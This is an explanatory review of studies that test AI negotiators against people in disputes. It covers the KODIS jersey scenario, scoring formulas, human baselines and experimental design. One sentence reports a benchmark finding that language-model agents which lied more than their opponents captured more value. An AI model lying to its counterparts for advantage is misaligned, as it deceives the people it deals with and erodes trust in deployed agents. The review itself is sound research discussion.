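# Testing AI negotiators against people in multi-issue disputes across cultures

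## What it means for an AI to negotiate well with people

An AI negotiator is a computer program that exchanges offers, and often arguments, with another party to reach an agreement. Companies already use such programs. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers; Nibble, a haggling bot at the clothing retailer ASOS; and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese online market for second-hand goods. To test an AI negotiator, researchers have it bargain with people, usually in a role-played scenario with a cash bonus at stake. They then measure what the two sides agreed, how often the talks failed and how the people felt afterwards. Most of this research is about buying and selling, and a smaller part is about disputes. Some of the dispute studies include people from many countries, because people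 from different cultures may react differently to the same offer or insult.

### Disputes and deals

In deal-making, two parties consider a new exchange, and either can leave for another partner. For example, a buyer who dislikes one car dealer's price can drive to the next. But a dispute begins when one party rejects the other's claim, and the two are already connected in some way. The definition in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) adds that the rejection threatens the future of their relationship.

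Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, a collection of role-played disputes from more than 75 countries, explain why it matters whether people are settling a dispute or making a deal. People making a deal focus on possible future gains, while disputants focus on something that has already gone wrong, and much of what they bargain over is the harm of ending the relationship badly. Disputants are angrier and their positions are harder to shift. They also use other tactics, such as appealing to justice or threatening to sue.

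Earlier experiments found that anger tends to draw concessions in deal-making but provoke escalation in disputes. An agent that has learned to haggle well over cars may therefore have learned tactics that backfire when handling a customer complaint. Hale and colleagues complain that AI research has mostly studied deal-making but called it "negotiation", so a good result in "negotiation" may not apply to disputes.

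### A worked example

Suppose a customer buys a sofa, finds it torn on delivery and asks for the money back. The shop owner refuses, insisting that the sofa left the warehouse intact. The customer then posts a damning review. They now have two issues to settle. The refund can be full, half or none, and the customer can keep, amend or remove the review.

Each party assigns points to those levels according to its preferences. The customer cares most about money, so a full refund is worth 70 points and half a refund 35, while leaving the review up is worth 30 and amending it 15. The owner cares most about reputation, so removing the review is worth 60 points and amending it 30, while paying no refund is worth 40 and paying half 20. Every other level is worth zero. A party's score is the sum of its points on both issues.

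Each side also has a walk-away value, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiators often call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, describes it as the minimum against which to judge a possible deal, and the alternative can be anything from taking a strike to selling to someone else. In this dispute, the alternative is small-claims court, which is worth 25 points to each side after fees and lost days.

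The zone of possible agreement contains every agreement that both parties prefer to walking away. Five of the nine combinations of refund and review are in this zone.

| Refund | Review | Customer | Owner | Joint outcome | Total pie | Owner's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | 70 | 60 | 130 | 80 | 44% |
| Half | Removed | 35 | 80 | 115 | 65 | 85% |
| Full | Amended | 85 | 30 | 115 | 65 | 8% |
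| Half | Amended | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| None | Stays up | 30 | 40 | 70 | 20 | 75% |
| No agreement | | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | none |

The joint outcome is the sum of the two scores. The last two columns follow the definitions that *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses for its negotiation benchmark. Party *i*'s surplus is *s<sub>i</sub>* = *u<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is its score from the agreement and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its walk-away value. The total pie is *P* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, and the party's pie share is *s<sub>i</sub>*/*P*. With a full refund and no review, the customer gains 70 − 25 = 45 over going to court and the owner gains 60 − 25 = 35. The pie is 80, and the owner's share is 35/80, or 44%.

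Two fair-minded people might split each issue down the middle, with half the money back and a softened review, which gives them 50 points each. If the customer instead gives up the review in return for a full refund, the customer gets 70 points and the owner gets 60, so both are better off. This is logrolling, in which each party gives way on the issue it values less in return for the one it values more. It works only because their priorities differ. If the owner also put 70 points on the refund and 30 on the review, every agreement would add up to exactly 100, and neither could gain without the other losing. The room to gain by trading across issues is called integrative potential.

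The hard part is that neither party knows how many points each issue is worth to the other. The owner may assume that the customer is attached to the review, and the customer may assume that the owner mostly wants to keep the money.

### Several standards of success

An AI agent negotiating for the shop owner could be judged in several ways. In *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, a review of programs that researchers had tested with people, Lin and Kraus (2010) listed the highest payoff for the agent itself, the highest combined payoff, and the most talks that end in agreement. They declined to say which was best, but for their own purposes they defined a proficient agent as one that gets the best possible agreement for itself.

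By that standard, the agent should aim for a half refund and removal of the review, which gives the owner 80 points instead of the 60 from the full trade. But this lowers the joint outcome from 130 points to 115 and leaves the customer only 10 points better off than in court.

A customer with so little to gain may well refuse. Suppose the agent holds out for this deal and the talks collapse if the customer says no. If the customer accepts with probability *p*, the owner can expect 80*p* + 25(1 − *p*) points, which beats a guaranteed 60 once *p* exceeds about 64%. At 80% acceptance the owner averages 69 points, so the tough agent looks better when judged only by the owner's points. But one customer in five ends up in court, and the average joint outcome drops to 102.

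Pie share can also mislead because it ignores the size of the pie. An agent that persuades the customer to drop the matter, with no refund and the review still up, takes 75% of the pie. But that pie is tiny, so the owner ends up 15 points better off than in court. With a 44% share of the best deal, the owner would be 35 points better off.

None of these figures measures how the customer feels, and a customer can score 70 points and still be furious about having to argue for them. Researchers measure such feelings separately, as subjective value. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, warn that the personality that claims the most value for an agent may be far from the one that creates the most joint value, and that both may differ from the one that leaves the counterpart most satisfied. They treat how far these goals diverge as an open empirical question.

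Scores based only on the agreement don't show whether both sides kept it. Suppose the two agree on the full trade and the owner pays, but the customer leaves the review up. The agreement would be scored as 70 and 60, but the customer ends up with 100 and the owner with nothing, which is worse for the owner than going to court. Lying during the talks can also help a negotiator. In contests between language models, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the value.

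Which standard should count most depends on whom the agent serves and whether the parties will meet again. In disputes, a negotiator's own gain looks like a poor standard by itself. The parties had a relationship before the talks began, and a win that the other side resents may eventually do the winner more harm than good.

### Who bargains with whom

An AI negotiator's score of 69 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would have scored in the same role. Researchers therefore compare up to three pairings: person with person, person with AI, and AI with AI.

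The human baseline comes from pairs of people negotiating the same scenario with each other. It shows how hard the scenario is, how often people fail to agree and how much of the available gain they usually miss. It doesn't measure the AI, but it is needed to judge whether an AI's result is good or bad.

The direct test is to pair an AI with a person and compare its score with those of people who played the same role against similar opponents. The scores may differ because the AI bargains differently from a person, or because people treat it differently when they think it is a machine.

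Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the second cause by using only human players and labelling some of them "AI" to their opponents. The 2,234 participants played an online game in groups of three, in which any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. Players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round, solely because of the label. The gap was much the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting on a person's behalf.

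Fu and colleagues had people play a laboratory game with a real AI agent built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Two players take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, and they lose value with every delay. People offered less to the agent than to other people. When the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people did not offer it significantly more, but they were more willing to accept an unfair offer from it. A human beneficiary therefore seems to help an AI when people respond to its offers, but to help little when they make their own. Both games involve dividing a single quantity, with nothing to trade and no grievance, so the penalty for being an AI could be larger or smaller in a real dispute.

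Pairing AI with AI is quick and cheap. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts among nine language models, more than any laboratory could run with people. Such runs can compare many models or instructions and map how results change with the scenario, but they may not predict what happens with people. Lin and Kraus describe an earlier buyer-seller experiment by Catholijn Jonker and colleagues. When programs bargained with programs, the buyers usually did better than human buyers who bargained with humans. But when human buyers faced the programs, they did somewhat better than the program buyers had. Jonker's team thought the humans had forced the programs to concede more than the humans did.

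Equal scores can hide a similar problem. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded colored chips in groups of three, where each player privately valued the colors differently. All-AI groups then played from the same starting positions, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both models from May 2024 and long since superseded. With three colors, the human groups achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the best AI groups 62%. Although the scores were close, the people proposed fairly even trades that others often turned down, while GPT-4o made cautious, generous proposals that the other agents usually accepted. No group mixed people with AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have repaid that generosity or taken advantage of it.

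Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence is mixed on whether the three pairings resemble one another. They suggest using large AI-with-AI experiments to explore broadly and smaller samples with people to find where those results don't hold. This is a sensible approach to research, but a claim that an agent negotiates well with people still has to be tested with people.

### From rule-based agents to language models

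One of the first programs to bargain with people was Diplomat, which Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built in the late 1980s to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may break them. According to Lin and Kraus, it played well and most human players could not tell which player was the program, but the games took so long that too few were played for a statistically solid result.

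More systematic tests followed in the 2000s. Game theory can work out an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own, but the tests showed that people don't follow such strategies. In some experiments, an agent using one kept repeating the same offer, which frustrated people, and the talks often ended in an impasse, meaning no agreement. None of the agents in the review by Lin and Kraus used an equilibrium strategy. Their designers relied on rules of thumb and on learning from how people behave. One of these agents, the QOAgent, started with a short list of types its opponent might be and revised its guess after every offer and reply. It reached more agreements and scored more points than people in the same role, and the joint outcome was also better.

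KBAgent shows the learning approach most clearly. Oshrat, Lin and Kraus (2009), in *Facing the challenge of human-agent negotiations via effective general opponent modeling*, designed it for the common case where an agent meets each person only once and so has no history with that person. Instead, it uses a database of other people's past negotiations to estimate how likely people are to accept a given proposal and which proposals they are likely to make. These estimates would be useful in the sofa example, where the owner's agent should hold out for the tougher deal only if more than 64% of customers would take it. Records of earlier customers are the natural source for an estimate of that share. In experiments with people, KBAgent scored higher than another program that had already done well against people, and significantly higher than humans playing the same role. The advantage was in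 individual score, which measures a negotiator's own gain and is a poor guide to how the other party fared.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025) tested learning agents against people in the bargaining game Deal-or-No-Deal. The agents updated their model of the opponent during play. But most early agents communicated in structured or semi-structured language, and in 2010 Lin and Kraus listed threats, comments and promises among the things future agents should handle.

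Language models can apologize, accuse, explain themselves or bluff in ordinary prose. The person opposite can do the same, and no longer has to express a grievance by choosing from a menu of offers. When Hale and colleagues could not find a human partner for a participant within seven minutes, GPT-4 took the other role and argued the case by text chat.

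## Choosing the dispute and the comparison

A researcher testing an AI negotiator has to decide what the parties will argue about and whose results to compare with the AI's. KODIS is a useful model for both decisions because its designers published the scenario, the rules and how they matched partners. It is a good example of how to stage a dispute, but its comparison between human and AI negotiators is much weaker.

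### The jersey dispute

Hale and colleagues wrote the scenario with an expert in dispute resolution, intending it to provoke strong emotions and entrenched positions. One participant plays a buyer who paid $75 for a replica of basketball star Kobe Bryant's last championship jersey as a gift for a terminally ill nephew. The jersey that arrived was for a player the buyer had never heard of. The other participant plays the online shop's owner, who refuses a refund because all sales are final.

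Each participant reads a different private account of what happened. In the buyer's version, the website clearly advertised a Bryant jersey, and the seller has since deleted Bryant's name and is lying about it. In the seller's version, the website clearly stated that the jersey was not for a specific player, and this buyer has already had trouble with another shop and may be trying to get a lower price. Both have also posted bad reviews of each other. Each account presents the reader's own review as a fair warning to others but quotes the insults in the other party's review, so the buyer reads "FRAUD" and the seller reads "LIAR AND A CROOK".

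Because of these accounts, both people can argue in good faith and still contradict each other. Neither can prove their version, because they have no website to check. They can keep accusing each other, or they can settle the practical questions without agreeing on what happened, which is a skill that haggling over a price rarely requires.

The dispute covers four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and an apology. The refund can be full, partial or none, and each review can stay up or come down. The final agreement records separately whether each side apologizes, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible agreements. Before the talks, participants divide 100 points among the issues to show how much each matters to them, and these points later determine a cash bonus.

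### From the waiting room to an agreement

Participants signed up through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They first had to pass attention checks, such as describing the flavor of a tomato. They then filled in questionnaires, read their side of the dispute and entered an online waiting room, where software tried to match them with someone in the opposite role. The pair argued in English by text chat. The buyer wrote first, and then they took turns, with the chat box locked while each waited for a reply.

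After the pair had exchanged eight messages, either person could use a menu to make a formal offer or walk away. An offer had to cover every issue, and the other person could accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. The menu makes clear what the pair agreed, which can be hard to tell from a chat alone.

The eight-message minimum guarantees a conversation to study and stops people from taking the first offer just to finish early. But it also prevents a furious customer from walking away after one message, and an AI from showing that it could settle the matter in two.

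In one failed negotiation that Hale and colleagues published, the seller refused a refund and an apology but offered to take down their review if the buyer took down theirs. The two traded insults, and the buyer used the menu to propose that both reviews stay up. The seller again proposed taking both down, and the buyer walked away.

Between November 2023 and June 2024, 4,061 people took part. They formed 1,656 human pairs, and the other 749 people argued with GPT-4.

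### What a sound comparison needs

If an AI playing the seller reaches fewer agreements than human sellers do, it may be worse at settling disputes, but it may also have met angrier buyers or spoken at a different point in the conversation. A good design rules out as many of these other explanations as possible.

The most important safeguard is random assignment, in which chance decides whether a participant negotiates with a person or an AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in temperament, nationality, experience and even traits the researcher did not measure.

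The AI should also play the same role as the people it is compared with, and speak at the same point. In the bargaining game that Fu and colleagues ran with 78 people at the University of Osaka in March 2026, the player who made the first offer got 57.5% of the points on average when both players were human. In games between a person and the AI agent, the first mover's share was 62.4%. The first mover also lost less from each delay and could make the last offer, so these shares don't reflect speaking order alone. If the AI had always gone first, some of the first mover's advantage would have looked like skill.

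Zhu and colleagues controlled for speaking order but not role when they had business students negotiate the price of a property with OpenAI's GPT-5. They randomized who spoke first and based their main analysis on 68 sessions, split evenly between the two orders, but the students always played the seller. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie, which could reflect the model's skill, an advantage of being the buyer, or both. In a later exercise about a job offer, the researchers randomized role as well as speaking order. The students took 53.8% over 40 balanced sessions, which was not significantly different from an even split. They had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, so their better result may have little to do with the change in design.

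Researchers also need to specify the AI model, its instructions and any software around it, and keep all three fixed throughout the study. Zhu and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiate a job offer with each other. They captured 80% of the largest possible pie, significantly less than the 87% that pairs of students achieved. When the researchers added modules that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, the same model captured 90% and no longer differed significantly from the students. A report that Claude Opus 4.5 negotiates worse than people would therefore need to describe the setup.

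Even when a study describes its AI agent fully, its results come from only one agent. In one condition of Fu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 of the 100 points in 128 of 130 games. The human responses in that condition are therefore mostly responses to a machine's offer of 40 points, and people might have responded differently to a more generous or more erratic agent. Vaccaro and Curhan propose giving AI agents precise levels of warmth and dominance, which would let researchers vary such behavior deliberately. They caution that the same settings may produce different behavior in different models, so findings need to be repeated with several models.

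Finally, the human baseline should come from the same scenario as the AI negotiations. The 87% figure comes from 23 pairs of students who did not negotiate the property sale or the job offer that other students negotiated with GPT-5. We therefore don't know whether a human buyer would also have taken 60% of the pie from those student sellers.

### The people who met GPT-4

KODIS has an excellent human baseline of 1,656 pairs in the same scenario, but it falls short on the other requirements, especially random assignment.

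Participants met GPT-4 only if nobody in the opposite role joined them in the waiting room within seven minutes, so whether they met the AI depended on who else was online. Based on Hale and colleagues' counts, about 27% of Mexican participants met GPT-4, compared with 22% of Americans and 4% of Canadians.

Suppose, for example, that Mexican participants fail to agree in 30% of their disputes and Canadians in 10%, whoever their partner is. Of the 110 people from these two countries who met GPT-4, 95 were Mexican, so about 27% of the group would fail to agree. Of the 599 who met a person, only 254 were Mexican, so the failure rate would be about 18%. GPT-4 would appear to cause more failures, even though the partner made no difference.

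Comparing people within one country would remove that distortion but leave others. People may have gone unmatched because they signed up at a quiet hour, or because too many others had the same role. The unmatched people had also all just waited seven minutes, which may have annoyed some and led the least patient to quit.

The speaking order differs too. In human pairs the buyer always wrote first, but in disputes with GPT-4 the AI always did. This changed the order only when GPT-4 played the seller, because the human buyer then had to respond to the shop's opening message instead of opening with a complaint. This is unfortunate, because the seller's role is closest to that of a company's customer service agent.

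Hale and colleagues identify the AI partner only as GPT-4. They print the instructions they gave a model for labelling emotions in the chats, but not the instructions they gave the negotiating model. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so even a perfect comparison would mainly be of historical interest.

There seems to be no published analysis of the 749 disputes with GPT-4. Hale and colleagues limited their analysis to human pairs, and later studies have used the corpus for other purposes. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) uses it to compare the behavior of simulated disputants with that of people. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues tested whether a GPT model could tell when a mediator should step in, and found that it intervened more often in disputes with high frustration or no agreement. Neither study examines how well an AI argues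 its own side. KODIS therefore currently provides a tested scenario and a large human baseline, but no findings about AI negotiators.

A reanalysis of the data should probably start with the human sellers. Those who faced a GPT-4 buyer negotiated in the normal speaking order, and researchers could compare them with sellers from the same country who faced a human buyer at around the same time. This comparison would still provide weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

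A new study could fix the assignment problem with a small change to the waiting room. The software would wait until a buyer and a seller were both present, then randomly assign them either to argue with each other or to each argue with an AI that took the other person's role and place in the speaking order. Both groups would then have the same waiting times and the same mix of roles. The analysis would have to account for each pair producing two disputes in the AI group but only one in the human group.

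### What to tell people about their partner

KODIS was vague about whether the partner was a human or an AI, but implied a human. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which they thought they had argued with, then told them the truth. Godazgar and colleagues used the opposite deception, labelling human players "AI". They did not mislead anyone about how payments worked, and they also explained everything at the end.

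The main reason to hide an AI is that people behave differently when they know about it. Participants in the Osaka experiment, who knew which model they faced, opened with lower offers to the AI than to a person (an average of 38.2 points against 41.7) and reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with it. Less anger could change a dispute a great deal, since anger is much of what a negotiator has to deal with. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people showed less trust and fairness when they knew that an AI was making decisions for someone else, but behaved normally when they were unsure. If this also holds for disputes, the vagueness in KODIS probably kept people's behavior close to what it would have been with a human partner.

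However, hiding the AI changes what the experiment measures. If a shop's customers will know they are talking to a machine, the shop needs to learn how people react to a known machine. A hidden AI might calm them with an apology that would only irritate them if they knew it came from a machine. Deception also becomes less effective with use, because many people on paid research platforms take part in study after study, and those who have once learned that their "partner" was a program may be suspicious the next time.

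Asking people afterwards whether they thought they had negotiated with an AI is worthwhile but doesn't solve the problem. Those who guessed that they had may have done so because it argued strangely, so a difference between them and the others could come from the strange arguments rather than the belief.

A researcher can separate the two effects by varying both the actual partner and the description of the partner.

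| | Described as human | Described as AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is human** | Ordinary human baseline | Some players in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues |
| **Partner is AI** | KODIS, by implication | The AI games of Fu and colleagues |

Suppose that buyers rate their satisfaction at 5.0 out of 7 after arguing with a human seller, at 4.8 after arguing with an AI they took for a person, and at 4.1 after arguing with an AI they knew about. The AI's conduct would account for 0.2 points of the loss, and knowing that it was an AI would account for the other 0.7. Without the group that took the AI for a person, the researcher would see only the total drop of 0.9 and might spend months rewriting the AI's messages, which could recover only a little of it.

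For most practical purposes, the condition in which participants know they are negotiating with an AI seems more important, because it is closer to how an openly deployed agent would work. Hiding the AI is worth the ethical drawbacks when researchers need to explain a result, but less so when they only want a realistic setting.

The human baseline may also need protection from participants who secretly use AI. Petrova reports that people who were unsure whether an AI was involved often secretly relied on one themselves. In an anonymous online chat, participants could easily paste in a chatbot's replies, which would make the "human" results partly an AI's. This may affect the data from 2023 and 2024 less than data collected today.

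### How many issues to include

Each added issue gives the parties more to trade but also more to keep in mind, and keeping track of it all is harder for a person than for a program. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested at what point adding issues becomes harmful.

The study's 32 participants, recruited from local universities and institutions, played tenants negotiating a rental with a GPT-4 landlord. The two sides were making a deal and had no grievance between them. Each person completed eight negotiations, with one, three, five and seven issues, first without help and then with a visual aid. Every issue had seven options, and each side could see only its own points.

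One issue, for example, was which utilities the rent would include. The tenant did best with an all-inclusive deal, which gave the tenant 110 points and the landlord 20. The landlord did best if the rent included none, which gave the landlord 95 points and the tenant 5. The highest joint outcome was 135 points, for all utilities plus cleaning, compared with 120 for the middle option.

Without help, the tenants did about as well with three issues as with one. Their scores, measured as a percentage of the maximum, fell by about 1.1 standard deviations from three issues to five, and by almost one more from five to seven. The joint outcome did not change significantly with the number of issues, which suggests that the landlord gained at least part of what the tenants lost.

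The visual aid estimated which options the landlord would accept. It first gave all seven options on an issue equal probability, then updated the probabilities after each proposal using a simplified form of Bayesian inference. If the landlord proposed option 4, the program multiplied the probability of that option by 0.8, those of options 3 and 5 by 0.4, and the rest by 0.1. It then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. After one such proposal, option 4 has a probability of 40%, options 3 and 5 have 20% each, and the other four have 5% each. A second identical proposal raises option 4 to 64%.

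The full program also gave lower ratings to options outside the range of the landlord's past proposals and gave less weight to erratic behavior. It displayed the results as a grid, with the brightest green for options that were good for the tenant and that the landlord would probably accept. A separate bar showed how close the two sides were to an agreement overall.

With the aid, the tenants' scores no longer fell significantly as issues were added. Agreements moved closer to the efficient frontier, the set of agreements where neither side can gain unless the other loses, by an average of 12.4 points at seven issues but only 0.09 points at one. People also needed fewer turns, but it is unclear whether they needed less time, because Parmar and Silpasuwanchai report shorter chats in their results and longer ones in their discussion.

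These numbers are weaker evidence for the aid than they seem, because everyone used it second. By then they had completed four negotiations with the same landlord, and practice may help most in the complicated cases. The researchers chose this order because people who had seen the aid could not go back to negotiating as if they hadn't. But they could have had half the participants do the second block without the aid, to measure the effect of practice alone.

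The fall in scores after three issues is more convincing, since the researchers varied the order in which people faced the different numbers of issues. But no pairs of people negotiated the same rentals, so the experiment can't show whether an AI opponent makes the overload worse. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai cite a meta-analysis of more than 300 papers that found a similar threshold of three issues when people negotiate with each other, so the limit may have little to do with AI.

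The jersey dispute in KODIS has four issues, a number the rental experiment did not test. Difficulty also depends on the number of possible agreements. A rental negotiation with seven options per issue has 343 possible agreements if there are three issues and 823,543 if there are seven. The jersey dispute has 48, so it is probably manageable for most people while still leaving room for trades. A study with many more issues would partly measure working memory, and an AI could win without being better at handling the dispute.

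### What role-play leaves out

The people in these experiments were mostly students or anonymous online workers. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professional negotiators, and *Brave new procurement deals* tests a ChatGPT-based buyer with both students and professionals. Professionals are the right comparison for a purchasing agent, but a test of consumer disputes needs people who have really lost money and feel cheated, and these experiments did not include them.

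Hale and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were anonymous, were paid to take part and had no real relationship with each other. This is a serious limitation for research on disputes, because so much depends on the existing relationship. A buyer in KODIS has read about a dying nephew but doesn't have to explain to him why the jersey is wrong, and the seller has no other customers who might read the review. The scenario did make some participants angry enough to give up money by walking away, but we can't tell from this how angry a real customer would be, or for how long.

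The experiments also end when the two sides agree or give up. Participants who promise to take down a review never posted one, so role-play can't test whether people keep promises to an AI as often as promises to a person. It also can't test whether an unhappy customer would come back the next day, complain to a regulator or shop elsewhere.

The AI's position is artificial as well. A real shop's agent could look up the order and an old copy of the product page, and might find that the customer was right. It would also have to follow the company's refund policy, and the company would have to honor whatever the agent promised. GPT-4 had only the seller's side of the story and nothing to lose by giving a refund.

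## Deciding whose goals count: assigned or elicited preferences

To score an agreement, a researcher needs to know how much each term is worth to each party. The researcher can assign these values or elicit them by asking participants. When values are assigned, a participant who would care most about an apology may have to play a buyer who cares most about the refund. Elicited values let that participant pursue the apology and score well by getting it.

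The choice is especially important in research across cultures. If the researcher assigns the goals, culture can affect only how people pursue them. Letting participants choose their own goals allows culture to affect what they want as well, but the pairs no longer face the same problem.

### Assigned points

In an assigned design, the researcher writes a table of points for each role and shows participants only their own. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,030 text negotiations in which pairs of American online workers played campsite neighbors dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant received a random ranking of the three items. A package of the highest-ranked item was worth 5 points, the middle one 4 and the lowest 3.

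A random ranking could easily leave people arguing for things they don't care about, so Chawla and colleagues had participants think up reasons for their ranking before the talks. Many drew on their own camping trips, and one wanted water because the group liked to go running. The instructions also explained that everyone already had the essentials, so any of the three extras could plausibly matter most.

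The main advantage of this method is that the researcher knows the best possible joint score before the negotiation starts. If both neighbors have the same ranking, every way of dividing the packages adds up to 36 points. If one ranks food first and firewood last and the other has the reverse, the maximum is 42, which they reach when the first takes all the food and the second all the firewood. If the rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent items, the maximum is 39. A pair that scores 36 has therefore done as well as possible if their rankings match, but has missed six points if their rankings are opposite.

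PieArena also uses assigned preferences. Zhu and colleagues gave each side a private formula for calculating its payoff from any contract, so people and language models could face the same problem. The researchers could then measure the value each pair created as a share of the maximum available.

However, the table may have little to do with what the participant would want in a real dispute. Someone who feels that a public insult demands an answer may be assigned a table that gives the review only a few points, and may therefore trade the review away. The experiment would then measure how well that person follows a table rather than how they handle an insult.

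### Elicited points

KODIS uses elicited preferences because Hale and colleagues wanted to allow for cultural differences. Buyers divide 100 points among getting a refund, keeping their own review up, having the seller's review removed and receiving a formal apology, and write a one-sentence reason for each choice. One participant wanted to keep a bad review up because "He's a crook and will defraud others". Sellers do the same from their side.

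If the pair reaches an agreement, each person's score is

*U<sub>a</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i,a</sub>* × *ℓ<sub>i,a</sub>*

Here *w<sub>i,a</sub>* is the number of points that person *a* put on issue *i*, and *ℓ<sub>i,a</sub>* is how fully the person got what they wanted on that issue, from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides, and every other outcome counts as 0 or 1. The formula is an additive utility function, like the one in the sofa example.

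### What the average buyer and seller want

Hale and Gratch (2026) used the same jersey dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* and reported how people had divided their points. The buyer's figures below are the KODIS averages, and the seller's are averages for people who played the seller.

| Issue | Buyer's goal | Points | Seller's goal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
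| Refund | Full refund | 57 | No refund | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review | Stays up | 14 | Comes down | 30.3 |
| Seller's review | Comes down | 16 | Stays up | 15.7 |
| Apology | Receives one | 13 | Receives one | 15.1 |

Both sides care most about the refund, but the seller cares about the buyer's review more than twice as much as the buyer does. This allows a trade like the one in the sofa dispute, where the buyer gets the money and the review comes down. The next table scores four of the 48 possible agreements. All four include apologies from both sides.

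| Refund | Buyer's review | Seller's review | Buyer | Seller | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | Removed | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| Full | Removed | Stays up | 70 | 61.1 | 131.1 |
| Partial | Removed | Removed | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| None | Stays up | Removed | 43 | 54 | 97 |

The first agreement has the highest joint outcome of all 48. The buyer gets 57 points for the refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's review and 13 for the apology. The seller gets 30.3 for the removal of the buyer's review and 15.1 for the apology. The last agreement gives the seller 8.6 points more than the first, but gives the buyer 43 fewer.

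### Measuring the room to trade

Because participants choose their own points, some pairs have much more to gain from trading than others. Hale and colleagues measure this integrative potential by comparing the two lists of points:

*IP* = 1 − (***x***<sub>buyer</sub> · ***x***<sub>seller</sub>) / (‖***x***<sub>buyer</sub>‖ ‖***x***<sub>seller</sub>‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if both people divide their points in the same proportions and 0 if they put their points on entirely different issues, so potential runs from 0 for identical priorities to 1 for priorities that don't overlap.

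For the average buyer and seller, the top of the fraction is the sum, across issues, of the buyer's points times the seller's: 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1 = 3,089. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, 62.2 and 53.9, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared points. The cosine is therefore about 0.92 and the potential about 0.08.

The two lists must be in the same order by issue, which is easy to get wrong. "The other party removes their review" refers to the seller's review for the buyer, but to the buyer's review for the seller. If each person puts all 100 points on that goal, they want different things and can both have them, so the potential should be 1. Matching the goals by their wording would give 0.

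A potential of 0.08 suggests that the average buyer and seller have hardly anything to trade, but individual sellers differed widely. Sellers put an average of 38.9 points on refusing the refund, with a standard deviation of 20.4. A seller one standard deviation below that average would put 18.5 points on refusing the refund. If the other 20.4 points went to the buyer's review, making it worth 50.7, the potential with an average buyer would rise to 0.39, and the first agreement in the table would give the seller 65.8 points instead of 45.4.

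The measure has a more serious problem with apologies. It counts an apology as something the two sides compete for, although each can give the other one. Suppose both people put all 100 points on receiving an apology. Their lists are identical, so the potential is 0. But if both apologize, each gets 100 points and their joint outcome is 200, the highest any pair can reach. A buyer who cares only about the refund and a seller who cares only about the buyer's review can also reach 200, but their potential is 1.

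The scoring makes this worse, because receiving an apology earns points while giving one loses none. For the average pair, two apologies add 28.1 points to the joint outcome. That is more than the pair would gain by finding the best possible trade on the refund and both reviews, which would score 103 points, compared with an average of about 86 if coin tosses settled those issues.

Scores that ignore how hard it is to apologize could distort a comparison between people and AI. A person who feels cheated may find it painful to apologize, but a language model can do so in its first message. An AI that apologized freely would raise the joint outcome without learning anything about the other side's priorities. Researchers could fix this by also letting participants assign points to not having to apologize. At the least, they should report the joint outcome with and without apologies.

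### What the points can't express

Adding two people's scores assumes that a point means the same to both. But everyone has exactly 100 points to divide, so a furious buyer gets the same total as one who barely cares.

Even small differences in how much a point is worth to each party can change which agreement looks best. In the agreement with the highest joint outcome, the seller's review is removed, because removing it is worth 16 points to the buyer and keeping it up is worth 15.7 to the seller. If the seller's points counted for 2% more, the best agreement would leave the review up. If they counted for 50% more, it would include no refund. Points convert to bonus money at the same rate for both roles, but a buyer and a seller who earn equal bonuses may not be equally satisfied.

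The Nash bargaining solution is one way to avoid comparing points between people. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their walk-away values. Doubling one person's points would double every product, so the choice would stay the same. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) uses this solution to identify fair agreements. If walking away is worth zero, the first agreement in the table has a product of 86 × 45.4 = 3,904, and the second has 70 × 61.1 = 4,277. The Nash solution is the second agreement, which has almost as high a joint outcome and a much more even split.

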